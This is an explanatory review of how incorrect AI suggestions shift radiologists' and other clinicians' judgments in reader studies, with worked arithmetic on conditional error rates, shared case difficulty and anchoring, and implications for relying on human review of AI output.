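# How incorrect AI suggestions shift expert readers, and what this implies for human review of AI output

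## What happens in a reader study, and what counts as following a wrong suggestion?

Suppose a radiologist is grading a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and software displays an incorrect grade beside it. The radiologist can examine the whole image and overrule the software, but may still give a grade closer to the incorrect one than they would have given alone. Over the past few years, medical researchers have measured how often this happens to radiologists, dermatologists, pathologists and others who work with artificial intelligence (AI). These measurements also matter outside medicine, because many plans for using AI safely depend on a person checking its output, and that check is worth less if seeing a wrong output makes the person more likely to make a mistake.

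Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) set up this situation deliberately in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with the help of what looked like a new AI product. The product was a simulation, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis. The first 10 suggested grades were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

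The grades come from BI-RADS, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Doctors use a BI-RADS category to decide on the next steps in care, but it is not a diagnosis, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). In *Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance*, a study of breast ultrasound, Barinov, Jairaj and colleagues (2018) say the boundary between categories 3 (probably benign) and 4a (suspicious) has the most clinical impact. A reader can therefore give a wrong grade without missing a cancer, and the error rate for grades can be well above the error rate for decisions.

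Computer-aided detection (CAD), the earlier generation of software, marks suspicious areas on the image but gives no grade, leaving the judgment to the reader. Both a mark and the absence of one count as suggestions. A false-negative suggestion misses disease that is present, and a false-positive suggestion flags disease that is absent. Researchers score readers on sensitivity, the share of diseased cases they correctly flag, and specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly clear. False-negative suggestions occur only on diseased cases, so they can affect only sensitivity, while false-positive suggestions can affect only specificity.

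### How researchers build the test

In a reader study, clinicians interpret a fixed set of cases whose true answers the researchers already know. The cases usually come from an archive, and typically several readers each interpret all of them, both with and without the software. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for makers of radiology CAD, recommends such comparisons and describes many of the ways they can mislead.

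Researchers have to establish the true answer for each case. A biopsy normally confirms a cancer. Showing that a patient is healthy is harder, so researchers rely on follow-up. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, counted a mammogram as normal if the woman showed no evidence of cancer for at least two more years, and Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, used pathology or three years of follow-up. Sometimes a panel of clinicians has to decide, in which case FDA wants nobody on the panel to also serve as a reader. A biopsy can show that a breast contained cancer, but not whether the image deserved a BI-RADS grade of 2 or 3, so the "correct" grade in a grading experiment depends partly on someone else's reading.

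Evans and colleagues report that about 0.3% of screened women have cancer, so an unselected sample of 1,000 screening mammograms would include only about three cancers, too few for a useful experiment. Researchers therefore use sets with a higher proportion of cancers. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* used 75 examinations with cancer and 75 without, and *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* used 129 malignant lesions and 129 benign ones.

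Enriching a test set with cancers changes how people read it. Evans and colleagues inserted 50 cancers and 50 normal cases into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, and later had six of its fourteen radiologists read all 100 in a single session. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Prevalence was not the only difference, since real patients seemed to be at stake in the clinic, but the direction fits earlier laboratory work on visual search, which found that people who rarely find a target become less ready to report one. The miss rate from an enriched set is therefore a doubtful guide to the miss rate at work, with or without AI.

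Studies of wrong suggestions often also select cases on which the software erred, because good software errs too seldom to fill a test set. Taib and colleagues assembled 60 mammograms on which a commercial program had missed the cancer in 14 and flagged a healthy breast in another 14, so it was wrong on nearly half the set. The FDA advises manufacturers against choosing cases by how the software performed on them. That is good advice for measuring how much a device helps on average, since choosing cases this way could produce almost any average. But researchers who want to know how readers behave when the software fails have little choice but to collect failures. The drawback is that readers may notice how often the software fails and begin to discount it.

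What readers know beforehand varies. In the ultrasound study, the researchers told readers that about half the lesions were malignant so that they wouldn't shift their thresholds based on a wrong guess. The readers in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* watched a ten-minute video and worked through 100 practice cases that showed both the software's decision and the correct answer. Barinov and colleagues gave their three radiologists half an hour of instruction on the program's output and standalone accuracy. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment learned from experience, through ten correct suggestions in a row. Readers in such studies all know that no patient's care depends on their answers. They often work from the image alone, without the patient's history. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United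 States* explains that this is because the purpose is to isolate the effect of the aid, not to measure how well clinicians perform in the real world.

### Automation bias, anchoring and mere agreement

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over other evidence, including one's own reading. Researchers first described it in aviation. The classic definition, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes in a discussion of hiring software, describes automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking" and distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. In an omission error, people overlook a problem because the system failed to flag it. In a commission error, they follow a system's wrong instruction.

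Anchoring is the tendency for a value someone has already seen to pull their later judgment towards it, whatever its source. It can happen even if the person doesn't trust machines or the value is irrelevant. If a radiologist shifts towards a rating of 2 after seeing a 2 on the screen, and would have shifted just as far if a colleague had written it there, anchoring is enough to explain the shift. Automation bias is needed only to explain any extra shift that occurs when the 2 comes from software. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert, so the extra shift may be small.

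Publications differ on how anchoring relates to automation bias. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measure the two separately in pathologists but describe anchoring as a facet of automation bias. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats anchoring on the first suggestion as one of the mental shortcuts behind over-reliance. Conti (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, lists anchoring and automation bias as distinct. But one of Conti's examples of anchoring is a radiologist who trusts an AI tool's low malignancy score over their own initial concern, which most people would call automation bias.

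A reader who gives the same wrong answer as the software has not necessarily followed it, because they might have given that answer anyway. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, makes the general point that agreement with AI does not show how the advice influenced anyone.

### Two error rates, N and c

The unaided error rate, N, is the probability that a reader errs on a class of cases without seeing AI output. The conditional error probability, c, is the probability that the reader errs when the AI output shown is wrong. A safety analyst who relies on a human reviewer needs to know c, and also needs N for the same cases to work out how much of c the suggestion caused.

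Take an invented set of 100 cases, which a reader goes through once without AI and once with it.

| | Cases | Reader's errors without AI | Reader's errors with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI output right | 90 | 16 | 5 |
| AI output wrong | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| All cases | 100 | 20 | 12 |

On the ten cases that the software gets wrong, N is 40% (4 in 10) and c is 70% (7 in 10), so the suggestions caused 30 percentage points of error. Across the whole set, N is only 20%. It is higher on these ten cases because they were hard for the reader as well as for the software, an overlap called shared difficulty. Subtracting the overall 20% from 70% would wrongly attribute 50 points of error to the suggestions.

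In the bottom row, accuracy rises from 80% to 88% with AI, even though the reader errs on seven of the ten cases where the software is wrong. Correct output prevented 11 errors and incorrect output added 3. If the reader had erred on all ten, the total would have been 15 errors, compared with 20 without AI, and the software would still have looked like an improvement.

The arithmetic is general. Let p be the share of cases on which the software errs and e the reader's error rate when its output is right. Write N(right) and N(wrong) for the unaided error rates on the two classes of case. Average accuracy rises with AI whenever

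(1 − p) × (N(right) − e) > p × (c − N(wrong)).

If p is small, the right-hand side is small whatever c is. With the rates in the table, the net effect changes from a gain to a loss when p reaches about 29%. The same reader, behaving the same way, would therefore look better off with software that errs on 10% of cases and slightly worse off with software that errs on 30%. This means a gain in average accuracy is not evidence that c is low. Real data can follow this pattern. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, accuracy rose by 13.4 points where the AI was correct and fell by 4.8 where it was not, and an average over mostly correct output would hide the fall.

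### What each design can identify

How much researchers can learn about N and c depends on who reads which cases and when the suggestion appears. Dratsch and colleagues compared mammograms with wrong suggestions against mammograms with right ones, without an unaided reading. This design yields c directly. In the invented set, it would give error rates of 70% and 6%, but the 64-point gap overstates the effect of a wrong suggestion because it also includes the help readers got from right suggestions and the greater difficulty of the ten cases. Researchers can control for difficulty by rotating the wrong suggestions, so that each image carries a right grade for some readers and a wrong one for others. They need an unaided reading to account for the help. When RSNA describes accuracy as falling under wrong suggestions, the fall is measured from accuracy with the correct answer on the screen.

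If the same readers take the same cases with and without AI, researchers can get both N and c, provided they report separately on the cases where the AI was wrong. An average over all cases, such as the higher mean score with AI in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, leaves c unknown. Readers may remember cases from the first session, so FDA recommends a gap of at least four weeks before the second. Taib and colleagues left six weeks, and Rosbach and colleagues left two. The order of the sessions can also affect the results. In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, all readers worked unaided in the first round and with AI in the second, so the effect of the AI can't be separated from other changes between rounds, such as growing familiarity with the test. A cross-over design avoids this by having readers take half the cases with AI in the first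 session and the other half with AI in the second.

Using different readers with and without AI removes the memory problem, but small groups of readers may differ by chance, and no one can see whether a given reader changed their mind. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, some with the language model GPT-4 and some without. Comparing their average scores is a fair test of whether access helps, but estimating c would require identifying the cases on which the model misled them. In another trial from the same review, all 44 physicians had a language model, and for one group the researchers put serious errors into the model's suggestions on three of six cases. Both groups worked through the same six cases, so differences in case difficulty don't affect the comparison. However, the trial only compares wrong advice with right advice, because every group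 received advice.

AI-second reading, in which the reader commits to an answer before the suggestion appears, is the design that records changes of mind. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the possible outcomes. When the first decision is right and the AI is wrong, keeping the decision counts as correct self-reliance and changing it as over-reliance. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) considers only cases where the first decision differs from the AI's and, among those where the AI is wrong, counts the share in which the user switches. Suppose that in the invented set the reader's four wrong first answers stay wrong. Six first answers were right, three of those flip, and over-reliance comes to 50%. The same ten cases have now produced a c of 70%, an over-reliance rate of 50% and an added error of 30 points, and anyone comparing studies has to check which of these an author is reporting. (The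 net form of the 50% is the dependence coefficient, d; for numerical estimates the usual measure of movement is the weight of advice.)

This design cannot reveal reliance when the reader's first decision and the advice agree, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* notes. A reader may call a cancer benign, see that the software agrees, and skip a recheck that would have caught it, and the data will not show this. The first answer may also be a poor baseline. FDA worries that readers who know they will get a second look may flag too little on the first, which would make the software seem more helpful than it is. But Barinov and colleagues found that suggestions moved their radiologists less when they came after a first reading than when they came with the image, and they suspect that people defend an opinion once they have formed it. If so, a value of c from AI-second reading will be too low for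 a clinic that uses AI-first reading, where the reader sees the suggestion before forming an opinion.

### Planted errors and real ones

An experimenter who plants wrong suggestions can put them on easy or hard cases and use as many as the statistical analysis requires. This control makes it possible to separate the effect of a suggestion from the difficulty of the case, but it makes the study less realistic. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study with three readers of chest X-rays, the researchers set the false-positive boxes by hand, and they caution that such boxes may not reflect the errors or confidence levels of a working product. The direction in which this biases c is hard to predict. Readers may reject a planted error on an easy case because it is obvious, but a real product might have shown a low confidence score that put them on guard.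 Planted errors can also be too frequent. Sánchez judges that 12 wrong suggestions in 40 far exceeds the error rate of systems in clinical use.

Taib and colleagues used errors that a commercial program had really made. Cases that the software gets wrong tend to be hard for readers too, and a safety analyst wants that shared difficulty included because reviewers will face it at work. The resulting c is the relevant one as long as the chosen errors resemble the program's errors in general, but a large part of it may be errors that readers would have made alone. In the invented set, if an experimenter had planted the ten wrong suggestions at random among the 100 cases, N on those ten would have been about 20% instead of 40%. If the reader still gave up half of their correct answers, c would have been 60% instead of 70%, with 40 points due to the suggestion and 20 to the case.

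## How far do wrong suggestions shift mammogram readers?

In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the least experienced radiologists gave the correct BI-RADS grade 19.8% of the time when the simulated AI displayed a wrong grade, compared with 79.7% when it displayed the correct one. The table shows the results for all three groups of readers. Their experience, in months of reading mammograms, comes from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*. The last column gives the conditional error probability, c, calculated from accuracy under wrong suggestions.

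| Radiologists | Number | Mean experience | Correct grade when AI was right | Correct grade when AI was wrong | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% | 80.2% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% | 75.2% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 130 months | 82.3% | 45.5% | 54.5% |

Inexperienced radiologists correctly graded an average of two or three of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, while very experienced radiologists correctly graded five or six (45.5%). "Moderately experienced" meant little more than a year with mammograms, so 22 of the 27 readers were fairly new to the work. Only five readers were very experienced, and their results varied enough to give the 45.5% a margin of about 11 percentage points either side.

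When the AI's suggestion was right, all three groups scored about the same. Readers with five months' experience would not normally match those with almost eleven years, so the correct suggestions probably raised the novices' scores. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers acknowledged they had no unaided reading for comparison, so how much the suggestions helped is unknown.

We can still bound the effect if we assume that the 12 mammograms were no harder than the others, that right suggestions never hurt accuracy and that wrong ones never helped. Each group's unaided accuracy then lies between its two figures in the table, so wrong suggestions lowered the very experienced readers' accuracy by 0 to 37 percentage points. For the inexperienced readers, a drop near zero is implausible. They were right about 20% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, which is what someone would score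 by picking blindly among BI-RADS grades 1 to 5. Novices presumably do better than that on their own, so the wrong suggestions must have drawn them away from many grades they would otherwise have got right.

The inexperienced radiologists gave the software's accuracy a median rating of 9 out of 10 and their own grading a 2. The software was right on 38 of the 50 mammograms, or 76%. These radiologists were also more likely than the other groups to follow a grade that was too high. Their mean score on the experiment's measure of bias for such suggestions was 4.0, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced and 1.2 for very experienced readers. Accepting a grade that is too high can lead to an unnecessary biopsy, and accepting one that is too low can delay a cancer diagnosis.

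Effects were weaker in other experiments. In one, radiologists followed manipulated suggestions in 36.1% of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*.

### When a wrong grade changes a patient's care

Many wrong grades make no difference to the patient. Grades 1 and 2 both send a woman back to routine screening, and grades 4 and 5 both normally lead to a biopsy. If a radiologist accepts a 5 when the correct grade is 4, Dratsch and colleagues count an error, but the woman normally has a biopsy either way. If the radiologist accepts a 2 instead, she returns to routine screening without one. Both errors lower the percentage of correct grades equally. A c of 80% for grades therefore doesn't mean an 80% chance of wrongly deciding whether to call a woman back for more tests.

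Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, counted all changes of grade and, separately, those that crossed into grade 3 or grade 4, where care changes. Ten radiology residents, doctors still training in the specialty, read mammograms alone and then reconsidered them four weeks later with the output of a commercial AI program. They changed the grade in 216 of 2,230 readings (9.7%), raising it in 125 and lowering it in 91. That shift is much smaller than the one in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, but the conditions were also much less likely to produce a shift, because the residents could see their own first grade and nobody had planted errors in the output.

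A reader can also give the right grade and choose the wrong action. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, scored grades and actions separately and found that wrong suggestions harmed the choice of action more than the grade. They gave 20 residents 15 invented cases, which the language model ChatGPT-4 Turbo had written as text reports of mammogram or ultrasound findings. Each report came with an "AI estimated malignancy risk" as a percentage and a short interpretation. The percentage in the misleading version of a case differed from the one in the accurate version by 33 to 80 points. Two breast radiologists checked the cases and decided the correct answers.

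Half the residents saw each case with an accurate estimate and half saw it with a misleading one, so differences in case difficulty don't affect the comparison. Here too, no residents read the cases unaided. Their decisions about what to do next were correct 84.0% of the time with accurate estimates and 67.3% with misleading ones. Their grades were correct 72.7% and 62.0% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.06). In 19.4% of the cases that residents graded correctly despite a misleading estimate, they still chose the action that the estimate implied. Scoring only grades can therefore understate the harm as well as overstate it.

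Almost all of the fall came from the ten residents in their first three years of training. Their correct decisions dropped from 77.3% to 45.3% overall and from 92% to 48% on malignant cases, while those of the ten advanced residents barely changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%. The advanced residents held up far better than the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, but their task was easier because the written reports had already picked out the important findings. About half of the estimates were also misleading, which gave all the residents a reason to be suspicious. Residents did trust the misleading estimates less, rating their confidence in them at a median of 2 out of 5, compared with 4 for accurate ones, but the early-stage residents often still made the wrong decision.

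### Cancers that the software missed

Taib and colleagues measured recall decisions directly by having ten readers assess the same cases twice, first on their own and six weeks later with a program from the company Lunit. The readers worked for the breast screening programme of Britain's National Health Service and had a median of 14 years' experience. They marked any area that would make them recall the woman. The program outlined every region that it scored at 10 or more on a suspicion scale from 0 to 100.

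On the 14 cancers that the program had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the program. A typical reader found 10 of the 14 alone and 5 or 6 with the program. The error rate was therefore about 29% unaided (N) and about 61% with the program (c), a difference of 32 points. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives a p-value of 0.002 for the fall. If the team used the exact form of its statistical test (the Wilcoxon signed-rank test) on the ten readers' scores, that is the lowest value possible, and all ten readers found fewer of these cancers with the program than without it.

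In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, AI acted as the first of two readers. The human second reader missed 45 cancers, and the AI had also missed 32 of them. That overlap could have occurred simply because those cancers were hard for both to detect. Taib and colleagues can largely rule out this explanation for their result, because their readers had found many of the missed cancers without AI six weeks earlier.

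By contrast, readers raised fewer false alarms with the program, even on healthy cases it had wrongly marked. On 14 such cases, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. A typical reader correctly cleared 3 of these women without the program and 5 or 6 with it, so c was about 61%, lower than the N of 79%. If readers were simply following the program's suggestions, they should have recalled more of these women.

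### Did the readers search less?

Taib and colleagues tracked the readers' eyes in both rounds and measured fixations, which are pauses in which the eye rests on one spot. On the cancers that the program missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it (p = 0.03). The average fixation also shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds in one type of case. The team reported this change for the false-alarm cases, both in its abstract and in its remarks in Hall (2026), *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, but AuntMinnie reported it for the missed cancers.

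With AI, the readers' fixation rate fell by only 6%, while the number of cancers that a typical reader found fell by almost half. AuntMinnie gives a median reading time of 25 seconds for cases with no marks, which amounts to about 11 fixations with AI and 12 without. If the chance of finding a cancer were proportional to the amount of looking, each reader would have lost less than one cancer, not four or five. AuntMinnieEurope's commentary on the experiment, *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, nevertheless treats the eye-tracking data as the explanation for the missed cancers, on the grounds that a reassuring display made the readers look less.

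One lost fixation could still matter if it would have landed on the cancer, and an average over the whole mammogram can't show whether that happened. If the fixations in the false-alarm cases did get shorter, then slightly less looking accompanied worse decisions on one set of cases and better decisions on the other, so it is a poor explanation for either.

Where readers look may matter more than how long they look. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) tracked the eyes of 12 breast screening radiologists from 10 institutions as they read 150 examinations with and without AI. With AI, they looked at the area containing the lesion for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4, and looked directly at 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%. These percentages are low because the measure counts only the area close to a fixation, and radiologists take in much of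 the image with their peripheral vision. Their total reading time hardly changed, so they seem to have shifted their attention towards suspicious places and away from the rest of the breast.

In that experiment, the change in attention accompanied better performance. The area under the curve, the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy case, rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, though either increase could be due to chance. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that Jessie Gommers, who led the work, linked the benefit to the AI's accuracy. Extra time on the marked area helps if the software has marked the cancer, but if it marks nothing or the wrong place, the cancer lies in the part of the breast that now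 gets less attention.

This is a more plausible way for software to hide a cancer than a general decline in looking, but it probably isn't enough to explain Taib and colleagues' result either. The area the radiologists looked at directly shrank by about a seventh, and a loss of that size, spread evenly over the breast, would not halve the number of unmarked cancers that people find. Hall quotes Taib's team, however, as saying that correct output "did not alter fixation behavior". That is compatible with the smaller area, since people can make the same number of fixations in different places.

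Data on how long each reader looked at each missed cancer would show whether the reader never looked at it or looked and judged it harmless. The second kind of error can occur without any change in how readers search. In Dusunceli Atman and colleagues' study, early-stage residents had no image to search, and misleading estimates still roughly halved their correct decisions on malignant cases.

### Did they become more reluctant to recall?

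Readers who become less willing to recall anyone will miss more cancers and clear more healthy women. Both of Taib and colleagues' main results fit that pattern. On the 28 cases where the program was wrong, a typical reader recalled about 21 women in the first round, 10 with cancer and 11 without. In the second round the total was about 14. Correct decisions fell much less, from about 13 to 11. (These counts treat the medians as one person's scores, so they are only approximate.)

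A standard model of detection gives a rough estimate of how much of the fall in sensitivity general reluctance could explain. In this model, each mammogram produces some level of suspicion in the reader, these levels follow a bell curve, and the reader recalls the woman if the level passes a threshold. Raising specificity on the false alarms from 21% to 39% requires raising the threshold by about half a standard deviation, which would lower sensitivity on the missed cancers from 71% to about 51%. General reluctance would then account for 20 of the 32 points, leaving 12 for anything specific to the missed cancers. In a set of 14 cancers, 12 points is fewer than two cases. If the program's marks on healthy breasts made readers at all more likely to recall, general reluctance must have been stronger to outweigh that effect, and it would explain even more of the fall.

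The software is a more likely source of this reluctance than familiarity with the test set. It left most areas unmarked and gave low scores to some of the areas it did mark, which may have reassured readers about cases in general. Some of the reluctance might have developed without the software, since every reader took the unaided round first. But two-thirds of the cases were cancers, so familiarity with the set should have made readers less reluctant. Evans and colleagues' comparison of clinic and laboratory suggests that people who often find targets tend to become more willing to report them.

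The scores may also explain why readers improved on false alarms. AuntMinnie shows one healthy case in which the program marked three areas, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked something on this mammogram when working alone, but only two did with the program. The experiment counts this case as a false alarm because the program marked something, but a reader could reasonably take a score of 35 to mean that the area was probably harmless. If these readers did, they were still following the software, which happened to lead them to the correct answer.

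Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, also used a Lunit program, but counted its output as positive only from a score of 40. By that standard, the program would have correctly cleared the healthy woman in AuntMinnie's example. Their experiment followed a similar sequence, with unaided reading first and AI-supported reading six weeks later. It was much larger, with 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. Two radiologists read each mammogram, then discussed it if either had flagged it. With AI, sensitivity fell from 81% to 75% and specificity rose from 67% to 86%. The radiologists recalled 71 fewer healthy women and found 23 fewer cancers, because they missed 39 that they had found unaided and found only 16 that they had previously missed.

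The program on its own had a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 96%, so both of the radiologists' figures moved towards the program's. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists had become quick to recall while reading a set full of cancers without the program, and that software tuned to ordinary screening then made them recall less. Individual readers changed a positive reading to a negative one 168 times and made the opposite change only six times. This imbalance is weaker evidence of a general reluctance to recall than it looks, because the readers had started by flagging 444 mammograms and the program flagged only 276, which gave it far fewer chances to add a recall than to reverse one.

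Nearly all the changes to a negative reading involved cases the radiologists had graded 3, or "probably benign". One reader changed 48% of these to negative, and the two radiologists who shared the other reading position changed 30%. They rarely reversed a grade of 4 or 5. The two who shared a position reversed their reading on 29% of cases with distorted tissue but only 8% of those with calcium deposits, which show up clearly on a mammogram. The cancers lost through these changes were more often small than large. The software therefore had the most influence on cases where the radiologists were already unsure.

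In Taib and colleagues' experiment, the best test of whether readers became generally reluctant to recall women would be the 26 cancers that the program found. Generally reluctant readers would recall fewer of those women too, while readers who followed the program case by case would recall at least as many as before. Neither the team's abstract nor Hall nor AuntMinnie gives the sensitivity for these cancers. The radiologists in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* showed no sign of recalling fewer women with cancer when they had AI support, so software does not always make readers reluctant. But that experiment used different cases and readers, so it can't show what happened in Taib and colleagues' experiment.

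The answer makes little difference to c for these cases, since readers missed about 61% of the cancers the AI missed, whatever the reason. But it does affect whether to follow Taib and colleagues' advice that manufacturers concentrate on reducing false negatives because readers may dismiss false positives. If readers dismissed the false positives because their scores were low, the experiment is weak evidence that they would also dismiss one with a score of 90.

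### Radiologists and random numbers

Even a number unrelated to the image can shift a radiologist's judgment. In *Biasing Influence of 'Mental Shortcuts' on Diagnostic Decision-Making*, Branch, Santana and Hegdé (2022) showed radiologists a percentage and told them it was another radiologist's estimate of the chance that the next mammogram contained cancer, but a computer had picked it at random. The radiologists gave their own estimate before seeing the mammogram and a final one after. Because they were told the number came from a person, the study tested anchoring, not automation bias.

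The first estimates followed the random number because the radiologists had nothing else to go on. Seeing the mammogram then seemed to help surprisingly little. In the first of two experiments, with 12 radiologists, the final estimates separated cancers from healthy cases no better than chance. In the second, 15 radiologists saw a number on some trials and a blank on others. The area under the curve was 0.48 with a number and 0.71 without one, where 0.5 is chance. On trials with a number, each 10-point increase in a radiologist's first estimate went with an average increase of about 5 points in the final estimate.

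Branch and colleagues conclude that anchoring can override the evidence in the image. The random numbers clearly influenced the estimates, but there is weaker evidence that the radiologists ignored the mammograms altogether. Each radiologist completed only 12 trials, so the researchers had to pool everyone's answers. In their statistical model, the presence of cancer added 0.5 to the final estimate when there was a random number and 9.2 when there was none, with standard errors of 4.6 and 5.8. With errors that large, the difference could easily be due to chance. Some trials also showed the mammogram for only a fifth of a second, and only six of the 15 radiologists in the second experiment specialised in mammography. Branch and colleagues call the result a proof of principle and expect the effect to be smaller under most conditions.

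It was also reasonable for the radiologists to give the number some weight, because they believed it was the opinion of a colleague who had examined the same mammogram. Their mistake was to trust a worthless source, and Branch and colleagues point out that 12 trials may have been too few for the radiologists to discover this. More trials might not have been enough, because Dratsch and colleagues' inexperienced readers still rated the software highly after 50 suggestions.

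## How much of the shared error comes from hard cases and how much from the suggestion?

Shared difficulty alone can make a radiologist and a program miss the same cancers. In an invented set of 1,000 cases, 800 are easy and 200 are hard. The reader gets 10% of the easy cases and 60% of the hard ones wrong, the software gets 5% and 50% wrong, and the reader never sees the software's output. The software is then wrong on 140 cases (40 easy and 100 hard), and the reader is wrong on 64 of those, or 46%. On the 860 cases that the software gets right, the reader is wrong on 136, or 16%. This nearly threefold difference comes entirely from case difficulty, but someone who knew only the two rates might attribute it to the software's wrong output.

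Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, give the general formula for a reader and a program that search separately:

P(both miss) = P(program misses) × P(reader misses) + covariance.

The covariance is positive if the cases that are hard for the program tend to be hard for the reader too. In the invented set, the product is 14% × 20% = 2.8%, but both err on 6.4% of cases, so the covariance adds 3.6 points. According to *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026), earlier work on human–AI teams commonly leaves this term out by assuming that human and AI errors are independent, an assumption that fails if the two share systematic weaknesses.

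Readers can make more errors with the software than without it because its suggestions mislead them or because their threshold for flagging anything changes. The second may have happened in Taib and colleagues' experiment. Cases that the software gets right help to tell the two apart, because readers with a stricter threshold recall fewer cases even when the software has marked the cancer correctly.

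### Twenty readers with CAD and nineteen without

*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) is one of the clearest attempts to separate the difficulty of cases from the influence of the program. The study was designed to estimate the conditional error probability, c, which is how often readers err when the program has erred. An earlier British trial of the same program, R2 ImageChecker, had included too few cancers that the program missed. The team therefore assembled 60 mammograms, 30 of them with cancer, and deliberately chose 20 of the 30 cancers from those the program had missed. On 11 of those 20 it had marked only the wrong places, and on 9 it had marked nothing.

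Twenty readers from the earlier trial read this set with CAD and recalled only 52% of the women with cancer. The team could not tell whether the program had misled them or the cancers were unusually hard, so it asked 19 other readers to read the same mammograms without CAD.

| Cancers | Number | Recalled without CAD | Recalled with CAD | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked | 10 | 90% | 81% | 9 points |
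| Marked only in the wrong places | 11 | 66% | 53% | 13 points |
| Unmarked | 9 | 46% | 21% | 25 points |

Across all 20 cancers that the program missed (the average of the last two rows, weighted by number of cancers), readers missed about 43% without CAD (N) and 61% with it (c), a difference of 18 points. So about 70% of the errors that readers made with CAD on these cancers would be expected without it.

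Across all 30 cancers, the unaided miss rate was 32%. The 61% can be divided into that 32%, 11 points because the cancers the program missed were harder than average, and 18 points for reading with CAD.

The 11 points attributed to difficulty depend on how the team composed the set. The program had missed two-thirds of the cancers in it, so the average cancer was already hard. If the program had missed only 10%, roughly what earlier evaluations suggested, unaided readers would have missed about 13% of all the cancers in the set, and difficulty would have accounted for 30 points. The 43%, the 61% and the 18-point difference between them would have stayed the same. A better measure of how much difficulty the readers and the program shared is that unaided readers missed 43% of the cancers the program missed and only 10% of those it found.

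### Did CAD cause the whole difference?

The team decided to add the unaided reading only after seeing the first results, so it could not assign readers to the two groups at random. Alberdi and colleagues describe the groups as equivalent in experience and qualifications, but 12 of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without. The materials also differed slightly. Both groups read the original films, but the readers with CAD also had printed copies of the mammograms with the program's marks, while the others had an outline diagram instead.

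Six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram, judging by the answers of six experienced readers from the unaided group who reviewed the cases again knowing where each cancer was. Four of these cancers were unmarked and two were marked in the wrong places. Excluding all six, readers recalled 54% of the women with unmarked cancers when working unaided and 33% with CAD. For wrongly marked cancers, they recalled 67% unaided and 55% with CAD. Over the remaining 14 cancers that the program missed, N is about 38% and c about 53%, so the difference shrinks only from 18 points to 15.

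The published percentages imply that unaided readers recalled about 36% of the women with the four invisible cancers that CAD left unmarked, and that readers with CAD recalled about 6%. If those cancers really were invisible, a reader could have recalled the women only because something else on the mammogram looked suspicious. In a later analysis of readers' notes from the earlier trial, *CAD in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2008) found that about 13.5% of recalls of women with cancer rested on a spot that was not the cancer. So part of the fall in sensitivity with CAD may come from fewer of these lucky recalls, rather than from readers missing cancers they would otherwise have recognised.

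Readers with CAD also recalled fewer of the women whose cancer the program had marked correctly, 81% compared with 90% for unaided readers. That difference could be due to chance, but the figure should have risen if readers were following the marks. Among healthy women, readers with CAD recalled 6% of those with unmarked mammograms and 8% of those with marked ones, compared with 12% and 13% for unaided readers. The group with CAD recalled fewer women in every category, as one would expect if its threshold was stricter.

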